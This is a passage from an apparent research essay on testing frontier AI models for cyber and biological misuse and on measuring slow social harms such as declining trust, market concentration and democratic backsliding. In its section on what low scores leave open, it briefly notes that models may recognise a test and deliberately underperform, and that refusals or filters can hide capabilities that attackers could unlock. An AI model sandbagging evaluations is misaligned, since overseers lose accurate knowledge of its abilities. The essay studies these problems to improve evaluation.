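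Cyber tests can avoid most of this work, because the outcome is already on a computer. Evaluators commonly set up a practice system and hide a string of text where only a successful intruder could read it. If the model returns the right string, it has broken in, and a program can check the answer at once. No one has to collect samples or keep graders from knowing which group a result came from.

The test also doesn't need human participants if the threat model is an attack that the AI carries out alone. It doesn't need a control group either, because the practice system would stay intact if nobody attacked it. The practice target can be an exact copy of software that people use, such as a web browser, whereas Active Site's harmless virus only resembled a dangerous one.

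Automatic grading is less convincing when the outcome happens outside the computer. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, a program scores designs without anyone building them. Anthropic acknowledges that the program may reject some designs that would work and pass some that would not, and it plans to retire the test.

Test designers also have to worry that a model has already seen the answers. OpenAI's Astra model got a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently.

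Researchers still recruit people when they want to know who gains from the AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial run at RAND for the UK AI Security Institute, with 157 participants of varying skill. Most of the estimated gains in completing whole attacks were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Unlike Active Site's trial, this one left the models' safeguards on, and half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused. An automated test would have missed the difference between novices and technical participants and the time people lost to refusals.

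### How a result led to safeguards

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the preset "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

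OpenAI began to act in August, before it was sure that Astra met this standard. At that point, its finding was based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert opinion. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the new monitoring and a pause in internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra met the threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. It based the decision on both automated benchmarks and expert-led assessments. It had slowed Astra's release while it strengthened its protections. It limited the most advanced cyber capabilities at first to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later for defensive work.

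OpenAI warned that the safeguards might block ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on September 3, two days after the "Critical" finding.

So the finding changed the conditions of the release without preventing it. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran much of the testing, and judged for itself that its safeguards were sufficient. Words such as "many" and "well-protected" are also open to interpretation. Still, the company had committed in advance to stronger safeguards at this level, and it could put them in place without first persuading anyone else.

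Anthropic has acted under similar uncertainty in biology. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic had named 0.80 as a notable score for both. The company says it is hard to be fully confident whether the model passes its threshold for helping people who have basic training, but it applies the corresponding safeguards anyway. Once those are in place, it may spend less effort on determining whether a model has passed the threshold.

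### Why these tests were possible

Two of the properties these tests rely on have little to do with measurement. One is that people agree the outcome is bad. Experts argue about how likely a novice is to make a dangerous virus with AI, but hardly anyone thinks it would be good if more novices could. That agreement makes it easier for a company to promise action before it knows a test's result. Gupta and colleagues name five developers whose safety frameworks tie release to risk thresholds (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon), although the companies differ considerably in how they define and test those thresholds.

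The other is that one developer can act on the result. OpenAI controls who uses Astra, so it can restrict access or tighten the safeguards later. It would lose much of that control if it published the model's weights, the files that let anyone run the model on their own computers. METR similarly says that its proposal for twice-yearly trials only works if developers can still tighten safeguards after a release.

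| Enabling property | What it makes possible | Active Site's trial | Cyber tests of Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known end point | Grading without knowing who had AI, or grading by a program | All three core tasks completed | A practice system breached |
| Short duration | A result while it can still affect decisions about the model | Eight weeks of sessions | First finding after a few days of evaluations |
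| Available control group | Attributing a difference to AI | 76 novices with only the internet | Not needed when the model works alone |
| Agreement that the outcome is bad | Setting a criterion in advance | More novices able to make a virus | More systems open to attack |
| One developer able to act | Turning a result into safeguards | Each company can restrict its own models | OpenAI limited access and added monitoring |

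## What acute-harm tests fail to show

Acute-harm tests are easier to run, but their results aren't easy to interpret. In February 2026, tests of people working at computers and tests of people working in a laboratory gave very different answers even to the narrow question of how much AI helps a novice.

### From the screen to the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Ten of the novices came from fields such as English, philosophy and political science. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers assigned each of them to work either with AI or with only the internet, usually on a single coding task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

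AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is the factor by which the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) increased; the share of right answers grew by a factor of about 3.5. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7 percent and the experts 22.2 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

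AI made no clear difference on one of the eight task sets. The researchers had given every participant in that set the scientific paper the task was based on, and people without AI scored slightly higher, 58 percent against 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for the paper. If so, some of the uplift on the other tasks may have come from AI helping people find the right source quickly.

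In Active Site's laboratory trial, by contrast, people with AI finished the core tasks no more often than people without it. Both studies used several of the same mid-2025 models, so differences between models probably don't explain much of the gap.

Hong and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Experts write most benchmark questions, in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants may also have got less help from the models than a skilled user would. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. But people who used the models more were no more likely to keep cells alive, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

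Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in computer-based tasks, where models working on their own often did better than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 percent alone, while novices with AI averaged 25 percent. A benchmark that tests only the model can therefore overstate what a novice can do with the model's help.

Newer benchmarks have the same limitation. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan a common kind of laboratory procedure and checks the plans in a simulator. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't directly measure whether models improve results in a real laboratory, since no simulator covers every variation in materials and handling. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) points out that a model's ability to find errors planted in a published procedure is not direct evidence that it can help a user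 work out why an experiment failed.

### Bad advice from old models

Some people took the laboratory result as confirmation that biology depends on "tacit knowledge", the skill people acquire only through practice. Others thought the models were not good enough yet. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tried to settle the matter in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. They went back to participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

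The reanalysis started with a decision that participants could make entirely at a computer. Before any hands-on work in one of the core tasks, participants had to choose the right materials from a list and a suitable method for combining them. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. According to the participants' notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more chose the right materials but the wrong method.

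Only 29 people therefore had any chance of succeeding in the hands-on part, and 12 of them did. Their success rate was 41 percent, about twice the 21 percent implied by the original count, which makes lack of manual skill look like a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41 percent as an upper bound. The people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful, and nobody knows how the other 31 would have done with those materials.

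The transcripts contained frequent bad advice, though participants may have made some wrong choices because they misread or ignored what the AI told them. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models often suggested the wrong materials for this task. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope much better with badly written questions. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. This is a plausible prediction, but people would still have to do the rest of the work by hand and might fail there instead.

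The last laboratory session took place in August 2025, the results came out six months later, and the reanalysis followed almost nine months after that. A finding that AI helps tends to stay true, because later models are usually at least as capable, but a finding that it doesn't help can stop being true with the next release. A developer who relied on that finding in late 2026 would be using evidence about models that had since been replaced.

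*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against treating inexperience as a safeguard and argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, because more than half of the internet group kept cells alive, far more than the designers had expected. But very few participants finished the whole core sequence, so inexperience was still a serious obstacle in 2025. The trial can't show how much of that obstacle would remain with better advice.

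### Too few successes, and controls who may have AI

The laboratory trial was also a weak test of its main question because successes were rare. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. It would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time.

By the usual formula, a trial would need over 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. That would come to almost $8 million at the original cost per participant. Designers could instead make the tasks easier so that more people finish, but easier tasks are less like an attack.

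Another problem is that people in the control group may use AI anyway, which usually makes AI look less helpful than it is. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, and participants in a long study go home every evening. Suppose 10 of 100 novices would succeed without AI and 25 with it, but a fifth of the control group secretly uses a chatbot. The control group's success rate rises to 13 percent, and the measured uplift falls from 15 percentage points to 12.

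The laboratory trial banned work on the tasks outside sessions, but it relied partly on participants to report whether they had complied. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a version of Google search without the summaries. They could track use of the models on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. Most participants doing the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat.

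Readers can judge such problems only if researchers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting the chemical and biological benchmark results that developers publish with their models. A developer that compares its model with people would describe who they were, how it recruited them and how it got them to perform at their best. Developers would also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, whether they had registered those conditions beforehand, and how much time their staff had to interpret the results before release.

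McCaslin and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts from companies, governments, universities and civil society on their reporting standard, complain that current reports often leave out basic details. Some developers report that a model scored above the human average without specifying which humans. Under the standard, if details could help an attacker, developers would show them to an independent body and publish its statement instead. But the standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could follow it in full while describing a poor test. Disclosing that some people in the control group had used AI would not undo the effect on the results.

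### What a low score leaves open

When a model completes a dangerous task, testers know that it can do at least that much, but when it fails, they know only that they didn't get it to succeed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can therefore give a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper one.

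On one cyber benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of one type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model different tools and working procedures, it exploited 71 percent of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A company that had relied on the first score would have badly underestimated what a model it already had could do.

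Missing some of a model's capabilities matters less in tests for misuse, because testers need only get more out of the model than an attacker could. Developers have some advantages over attackers, since they can test versions without safeguards and train a model specifically for the dangerous task. They lose most of these advantages if they publish the model's weights or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could probably outdo amateurs but might not match a government with its own specialists. Models may also recognize that they are being tested and deliberately do badly.

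Outside testers often start from a worse position than developers. The RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models could choose and operate specialized biology software. When a question involved some risk, the leading closed models often refused to answer, or a filter stopped them. Their low scores on those questions reflect the safeguards as well as the models' ability, and an attacker who got around the safeguards might see much better performance.

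Testers can also learn little from a very high score. SecureBio found that one unreleased model outscored every expert on the Virology Capabilities Test. Once a model does that, the experts' scores are no longer a useful comparison. As scores approach the maximum, the test also becomes unable to measure further progress, a problem known as saturation.

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to find which benchmark questions still distinguish between models. This method, from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test taker together. A question that every model answers correctly can't show which model is better. Many benchmark tasks had become uninformative in this way, but a harder group still separated the models, and recent progress was concentrated there.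 Researchers think these harder tasks are the most relevant to real-world risk, but a benchmark score can't confirm that.

### Capability is not risk

Even a trial that avoided all these problems and measured uplift perfectly would not show how likely an attack is. That also depends on how many people want to carry one out, how hard they try, and how good the defenses are.

The harm AI adds depends partly on how many people attempt an attack. Suppose AI doubles the chance that any one attempt succeeds, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. If ten people try each year, AI adds about one successful attack every thousand years. If a thousand people try each year, it adds about one every decade. A laboratory trial would find the same doubling in both cases. The harm would also shrink if suppliers got better at refusing suspicious orders or health agencies got better at catching outbreaks early, and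 a trial wouldn't detect that either.

Barnett and Thiergart made an early version of the argument in 2024. They worried that test tasks may be poor proxies for real ones and that testers will overlook some routes to harm, and they concluded that nobody should mistake evaluations for guarantees of safety. They did not name attackers' intent, numbers and defenses as what the tests leave out. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) address intent directly in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They consider a capability "value neutral" and say it becomes a risk only through the intentions and actions of a person who uses it.

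The best reply is that a catastrophe may need only one attacker. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concludes from models' capabilities that they can already guide "motivated users" to develop biological weapons. If at least one such user exists, a developer doesn't need to know whether there are ten or a thousand before adding safeguards. This is a good argument for caution, but it leaves the size of the risk unknown. It also assumes that guidance leads to success, and the laboratory trial found little evidence of that for novices using mid-2025 models.

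Other researchers have tried to include the missing quantities. The Amazon and Nemesys study gave its participants characters with violent motives, so it assumed violent intent instead of estimating how common it is. The forecasters who estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak had to account for attackers and defenses somehow, but their answers were personal judgments.

The number of would-be attackers and the strength of a country's defenses are facts about a society that change slowly, for many reasons, and are about as hard to measure as citizens' ability to hold a government to account. Acute-harm tests are easier to design partly because they don't measure these facts. A researcher studying public debate could similarly measure only how persuasive a model is, but few people would accept the score as a measure of the state of public debate.

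A test that stops short of the final harm is easier to defend when that harm is an attack, because an attack fails if any necessary stage fails. Evidence that a model gives no help with laboratory work is therefore reassuring about any attack that requires that work. Similar evidence about one step in a decline in public debate is less reassuring, because the decline doesn't depend on any single step.

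### Watching people instead of counting successes

Most proposals for better uplift studies involve more participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues think seeking statistical power "does not make sense" for this kind of study, because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation. They would rather have a detailed description of what people do with the AI, including each mistake and how they recover from it.

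They reached this view after a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried a harmless three-day procedure, five with ChatGPT and the internet and five with the internet alone. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A first-attempt gap at least this large in ChatGPT's favor would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

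The observations were more useful because they revealed details that a count of successes would have missed. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The team saw this as a reason for failure. It also gave them an idea for a possible safeguard, which was to train a model to refuse specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

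The reanalysis of the laboratory trial also supports their approach. Rodriguez and colleagues could explain many of the failures because they had the trial's notebooks and transcripts, and that explanation is more useful for predicting the next model's effect than the P value was. But an observer who only watches ChatGPT help someone past a difficult step can't tell whether a search engine would have done just as well, which is why trials have control groups.

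Romero-Severson and colleagues also say that nobody currently uses uplift studies to make a simple "go/no-go" decision. This is only partly true, since several developers tie safeguards or release to capability thresholds. But companies have acted before they were certain that a model had reached a threshold, so a single decisive P value may matter less than the companies' frameworks imply.

### What money and repetition can repair

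More funding can fix the small samples and provide harder benchmark questions, although models will eventually saturate those too. Repeating a trial keeps its results more current, but they still lag because planning, ethical review and analysis take months. As a compromise, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running one or a few large trials to find exactly where AI helps people, then turning those points into simulated tests for every new model. This would be much faster than running a new trial each time, but it would work less well if a later model helped people in ways the original participants never experienced.

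Researchers can supervise a control group to prevent chatbot use for a few weeks, but they can't keep chatbots out of participants' ordinary lives. As AI becomes part of search engines and other everyday software, some participants in the control group will have learned the relevant biology from a chatbot before the trial began. People working without AI will also become less and less similar to the people a developer needs to worry about.

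Testers who try harder to draw out a model's abilities will raise the lower bound on what it can do, but they will never establish an upper bound. They also cannot get a complete list of the ways someone might attack. Better intelligence about attackers and better data on defenses would help estimate the risk, but testing a model provides neither, and attackers change their plans when defenses change.

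## Defining and measuring a social outcome

Before its trial began, Active Site could define success as a sample that met a laboratory standard. A researcher who wants to know whether AI is damaging an economy, a country's shared knowledge or its democracy has no comparable standard. People mean different things by these phrases, so many studies of slow effects run into trouble before data collection begins.

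### From an idea to a number

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level framework that Adcock and Collier published for political science in 2001. The "background concept" is everything people might mean by a word. The "systematized concept" is the explicit definition researchers settle on, including what they would expect to observe. The measurement instrument is their procedure, such as a questionnaire and a rule for scoring it, and the measurements are the numbers it produces.

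| Level | Trust in news |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Believing what journalists report, relying on it for decisions, thinking journalists are honest |
| Systematized concept | The share of adults who believe that most of the news they see is accurate |
| Instrument | A yearly survey in which 2,000 adults rate their agreement with one sentence from 1 to 5, where 4 or 5 counts as trust |
| Measurements | 48 percent in the first year, 41 percent in the fifth |

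Someone could object to the study's definition of trust because it doesn't count the kind held by a reader who thinks journalists are honest but often mistaken. Someone else could accept the definition but object to the survey, perhaps because it reaches too few young people. A better survey would resolve the second objection but not the first.

Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to separate arguments about what a concept means from arguments about how to measure it, partly so that more people can join in. Their example is measuring how often a language model writes text that demeans social groups. A person with a disability might point out that the definition leaves out being called "inspirational", without needing to know how a text classifier works. But AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a way of measuring it, without first defining it precisely. StereoSet and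 CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping, relied on crowdworkers without specifying what a stereotype was. The workers had to use their own ideas, which may have conflicted on points such as whether a true generalization about a group counts.

Researchers can't compare a measurement of an abstract concept with a known correct value, so they have to check it indirectly. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of check. In the trust study, a researcher could see whether the scores agree with those from other accepted surveys of trust, whether they merely reflect general pessimism about the country, and whether they predict related behavior, such as canceled subscriptions. Another check is how the measuring itself affects people. For example, if a government used the trust score to decide which broadcasters to fund, broadcasters might start optimizing for the score. Wallach and colleagues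 acknowledge that nobody can say definitively how much validity is enough, but they would ask for more when the stakes are high.

### Lists of societal harms

Evaluators often choose an outcome from a taxonomy, a sorted list of the ways AI might affect society. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) offers one with seven entries. It sorts threats by where they interfere with a society's capacity to form shared judgments and act on them through accountable institutions. For instance, AI-written submissions might overwhelm an agency that has to read public comments, or officials might make so many decisions with opaque software that nobody can check them. These threats are far more specific than a general weakening of citizens' ability to hold governments to account.

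They also describe how AI can make an indicator unreliable. Agencies often treat a long, well-argued public comment as a sign that its author cares about the issue and worked on the comment. If most people use AI to write their comments, length and good arguments no longer show this, even when every comment comes from a real, identified citizen. A researcher who measured civic participation by counting well-argued comments would then record a sharp rise, whether or not people cared more.

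*Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* (Berman, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues against using a taxonomy of societal impacts to evaluate AI, because impacts depend on the setting in which people use AI, some can't be measured on a common scale, and whoever writes the taxonomy has power over which harms get attention. For example, a developer that wants its model to work equally well in Indigenous languages would probably have to collect more language data, but some Māori and Aboriginal Australian communities care more about controlling that data themselves than about access to the technology. A score that combined access with control would hide the conflict between them.

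Berman and colleagues would put less effort into predicting harms and more into having affected communities or governments monitor AI in use. They make a good case against one universal score. But a community that monitors an AI system still has to define the outcomes it is looking for.

### Economic structure

Writers worry about different effects of AI on the structure of an economy. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite the economist Acemoglu, who argues that AI development favors automation that displaces workers over tools that share productivity gains with them. His concern is largely about who gets the income. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues are themselves concerned about citizens' leverage over their governments. Governments have historically depended on their citizens' work and participation, which gave citizens influence, and AI might end that dependence.

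People can keep their income while losing political influence. If a country automated half its jobs and used the profits to pay everyone a generous benefit, household incomes could hold steady, but workers could no longer put much pressure on the government by threatening a general strike.

One common indicator is labor's share of income, the part of national income paid to people for their work. It would fall in this imaginary country even though nobody had become poorer. It also doesn't show how that pay is distributed among workers. If a few thousand engineers get enormous raises while a hundred thousand clerks lose their jobs, labor's share might not change. Statisticians also have to assume how much of self-employed people's income counts as labor income, because a shopkeeper's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on owning the shop.

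Market concentration is another such outcome. A standard measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, squares each company's percentage share of a market and adds up the results. Four companies with 25 percent each give a score of 2,500. One company with 70 percent and three with 10 percent each give 5,200, which indicates a more concentrated market. The score depends on how the researcher defines the market. A market with forty sellers of legal software may look competitive even if all forty products run on the same developer's model. A high score also doesn't prove harm, since a company can grow by making a better product.

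Economists can at least calculate these figures from official statistics, which go back many years in most rich countries. Researchers who study shared knowledge have much less data.

### Epistemic health, and the trouble with trust

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) defines epistemic risks as threats to people's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and maintain "a healthy information environment". Somebody still has to decide what counts as "healthy". The paper names three ways AI could do damage: persuasion and manipulation, people handing their thinking over to AI, and feedback loops that narrow the ideas people and AI systems draw on.

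*Technohybridism* (2026) focuses on how machine-written material changes the phrases, distinctions and framings that a whole community shares, more than on whether individuals have good grounds for believing a particular AI answer. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) lists distortion, declining mental abilities and homogenization as separate risks. A society could do well by one of these definitions and badly by another. For example, if everyone consulted the same accurate assistant, people would hold more true beliefs but might have fewer ways of thinking about a problem.

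Factual agreement is hard to interpret as an indicator. A researcher can ask supporters of rival parties the same factual questions and measure how often their answers match. More matches could mean that the country has recovered a common set of facts, or that people are repeating what the same chatbot told them, including its errors. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list both the narrowing of publicly expressed ideas and the hardening of existing views as threats, so neither a rise nor a fall in agreement is clearly good.

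Source diversity can also mislead as a measure. Ten websites that rewrite one news agency's report count as ten sources, and adding a conspiracy site to someone's reading counts as greater diversity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that the volume of AI-generated material, though it sounds easy to count, isn't a sufficient measure of harm. The effects depend on who sees the material, how they check it and how institutions respond. The paper favors examining how information disorder affects coordination, for instance whether unreliable emergency messages hinder a pandemic response.

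The fall in trust from 48 to 41 percent in the hypothetical survey may have been justified, although most people would read it as bad news. Suppose that over the same five years, publishers replaced reporters with cheap automated articles, and the share of accurate stories fell from 90 to 75 percent. Readers would then have been right to become more doubtful. If accuracy had stayed at 90 percent, the same fall in trust would mean that people were dismissing good information. If trust had stayed at 48 percent while accuracy fell, the survey would show no change, even though its respondents were believing more falsehoods.

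*Technohybridism* draws on philosophers and psychologists who have described how people adjust their trust to how competent and well-meaning a source seems. Levy argued in 2022 that many bad beliefs are rational responses to a degraded environment. A researcher therefore needs to know whether people's trust matches the reliability of their sources, which a survey of trust alone can't show. Someone would also have to rate the accuracy of the news, and people who have stopped trusting journalists may not trust the raters either.

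### Democratic resilience

Political scientists have written a lot about democratic resilience in the last few years but have not agreed on what it is. Walz, Merten and colleagues (2025), in *From latest buzzword to conceptual framework*, call the concept "rather diffuse and underdeveloped". A systematic review, *How well does 'resilience' apply to democracy?* (2022), found that authors often used the term to repackage older ideas about democratization.

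*Democratic Resilience in the Twenty-First Century* (Croissant and Lott, 2024) defines democratic resilience as a democracy's ability to endure shocks and stresses peacefully and by democratic means, so that it avoids a lasting loss of democratic quality or recovers from one. *What is democratic resilience?* (Merkel, 2025) defines it as the capacity to absorb challenges and adapt to new conditions without a change of regime or damage to democracy's defining norms. The wording is similar, but Croissant and Lott's concept is meant for comparing large numbers of countries, while Merkel's is meant for case studies of one or a few. Merkel's concept also includes whether governments solve problems and make fair decisions.

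Other definitions would change a country's grade. *Democratic resilience in Europe* (Youngs and Panchulidze, 2025) separates resisting a threat from deeper democratic renewal, and a country with sturdy but outdated institutions could manage only the resistance. *Democratic resilience* (Ercan, Gromping and Gray) proposes a measurement agenda for Australia based on trusted institutions, credible information and social inclusion. If the definition includes trust, a country's resilience score could fall when voters learn that a ministry is corrupt and stop trusting it.

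Croissant and Lott separate how well a democracy has held up (performance) from the features that should help it hold up (capacity). They built an index of capacity and compared it with performance in up to 117 countries since 2000. Countries with more capacity were more likely to avoid a substantial decline and, if they did decline, to avoid a complete breakdown. But they could not confirm that capacity helped countries recover afterward. A single resilience score would therefore combine abilities that may not occur together.

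Performance is also hard to measure. A democracy that faced no serious threat for twenty years will look as steady as one that survived several. Researchers also have to decide how large a drop counts as a decline, and over what period. If a country's score on a scale from 0 to 1 drops by 0.02 every year, a researcher who looks for drops of at least 0.05 from one year to the next will never find a decline, even though the country loses 0.2 over ten years. But according to Croissant and Lott, combining a longer period with a low threshold makes researchers likely to overestimate how often democracies decline.

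The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) compares the kinds of data used to produce the scores. Expert ratings cover many aspects of democracy but leave more room for bias. More objective data, such as election results, may miss aspects that are hard to observe. Records of individual events, such as an attack on a court's independence, show in detail what happened in a country but are hard to combine into a comparison between countries.

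### An argument about decline, without AI

Political scientists disagree over whether democracy has declined worldwide at all, because some measure it with expert ratings and others with countable facts. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, collects ratings from thousands of country experts. According to Science News' *Is U.S. democracy in decline?*, V-Dem's 2024 report listed 42 countries becoming more autocratic in 2023, compared with 11 in 2003.

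Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), objected that evidence for a worldwide decline in democracy relied largely or entirely on such judgments. They looked for signs that required less interpretation and found that ruling parties had been losing elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Winners' vote shares had, if anything, shrunk, and leaders were not evading term limits more often. The evidence on the press was mixed, with more journalists in jail but fewer killed for their work.

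Little and Meng suggest two explanations for the mismatch. Experts may have started grading more harshly after years of alarming news about democracy. Or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that don't show up in counts of elections and term limits. They think expert bias explains at least part of the mismatch, and that people who claim a worldwide decline should provide stronger evidence.

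Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied on V-Dem's behalf in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). V-Dem's experts answer narrow questions, such as how much violence there was around an election, rather than grading "democracy" as a whole. V-Dem's index of electoral democracy has five components. Two of them, how many citizens can vote and whether officials are elected, are matters of fact. The other three are freedom of association, freedom of expression and clean elections, each of which combines answers to six to nine questions. A statistical model gives less weight to experts who diverge from their colleagues, so a few pessimists can't lower a country's score by much. Knutsen and colleagues acknowledge that the model probably would not correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter at once, though V-Dem has other safeguards against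 that.

They also point out that measures that look factual can depend on judgment. Little and Meng themselves mention elections in which it was hard to say whether the winner counted as the ruling party's candidate.

Researchers disagree about democratic backsliding partly because they define it differently. They tend to find less of it if they look only at competitive elections, and more if they include courts, the press and civil liberties. They also tend to find more if they compare years that are further apart or give populous countries more weight. On V-Dem's index, a worldwide trend is hard to see from one year to the next, but between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries clearly declined and 11 clearly improved.

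Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested whether experts' pessimism about democracy worldwide affects how they judge their own countries. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those who worked on the 2024 ratings, and 88 percent thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. The researchers asked a random half about the world before their own country, which should have made this half judge their own countries more harshly if pessimism about the world influenced them. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), this half gave their own countries an average of 0.31, and the other half gave 0.35. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

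The survey also asked whether restaurants in the expert's country had improved, and here the order of the questions did matter. Experts who had just been thinking about world democracy gave an average of 0.63, against 0.71 for the others, a statistically significant difference. So a reminder of democracy's troubles made experts more negative about restaurants but had no clear effect on their answers about the subject they knew best.

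These results are somewhat reassuring about V-Dem's ratings, but they are also compatible with a drop of up to 0.11 in the experts' view of their own countries. Changing the order of two questions is also a much milder treatment than the years of bad news that Little and Meng have in mind.

The two sides' trends differ less than their conclusions do. In a rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng describe the differences as "not especially dramatic". V-Dem and Freedom House, another organization that rates countries, show a modest recent decline, while the objective measures are mostly flat, with an even smaller decline. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) applied observable facts to three well-known indices and found that backsliding began later and was milder than some of the original scores suggested.

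In their rejoinder, Little and Meng also ask why leaders aren't staying in power longer if they have been weakening people's rights. Anyone who sees a large decline has to answer that question. Little and Meng offer one possible answer, that voters punish leaders who try to weaken rights.

These researchers had decades of data on most of the world's countries and still disagreed about whether there was a meaningful decline to explain. A study of AI's effects, which none of them attempted, would also have to attribute part of the change to AI, and the whole change may be no larger than the error in measuring it.

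### Nine papers out of 86

*Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on how generative AI might harm the information environment. Just over a third raised the fear that it would undermine democratic decision-making, and a little more than a fifth that it would reduce trust in institutions. Only nine claimed to measure any impact.

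Those nine publications used surveys or experiments. Some asked people whether they could tell AI-generated content from human work, or how confident they were that they could. Others tested whether seeing AI-generated content affected people's memory. All were one-off laboratory studies of limited topics and media. If a person in such a study mistakes a generated photograph for a real one, this shows that deception is possible, but not that a democracy works less well. Two other publications suggested measures for a whole society, such as tracking trust over time.

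The review covered only the information environment, so it doesn't show how often economists measure AI's effects. It is also almost two years old, and research has continued. Yang and colleagues, for example, have since collected the emerging evidence for each of their three mechanisms.

Lai and colleagues also held a workshop with 16 investigators and researchers on how to do better. One recurring problem was the lack of a baseline, a record of how things stood before generative AI. In their example, a researcher studying whether fabricated academic papers will erode knowledge would need to know how many unreliable papers there were beforehand. Databases record the papers that journals retracted, but only editors and reviewers know how many they rejected. The researcher would also need earlier surveys of how far people trusted science. This fairly narrow question therefore needs two baselines,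 whereas Freedom House alone uses 25 factors to assess democracy as a whole.

One approach is to ask a narrower question than whether AI harms democracy. A researcher could survey people who had planned to vote, find out where they got their information, and check whether it gave the right polling place. If AI-generated content had misled some of them, the researcher could count the lost votes. This would be a much better study, and election officials could act on its results. But even if nobody had gone to the wrong place, most of people's reasons for worrying about AI and democracy would remain.

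### Could convention settle it?

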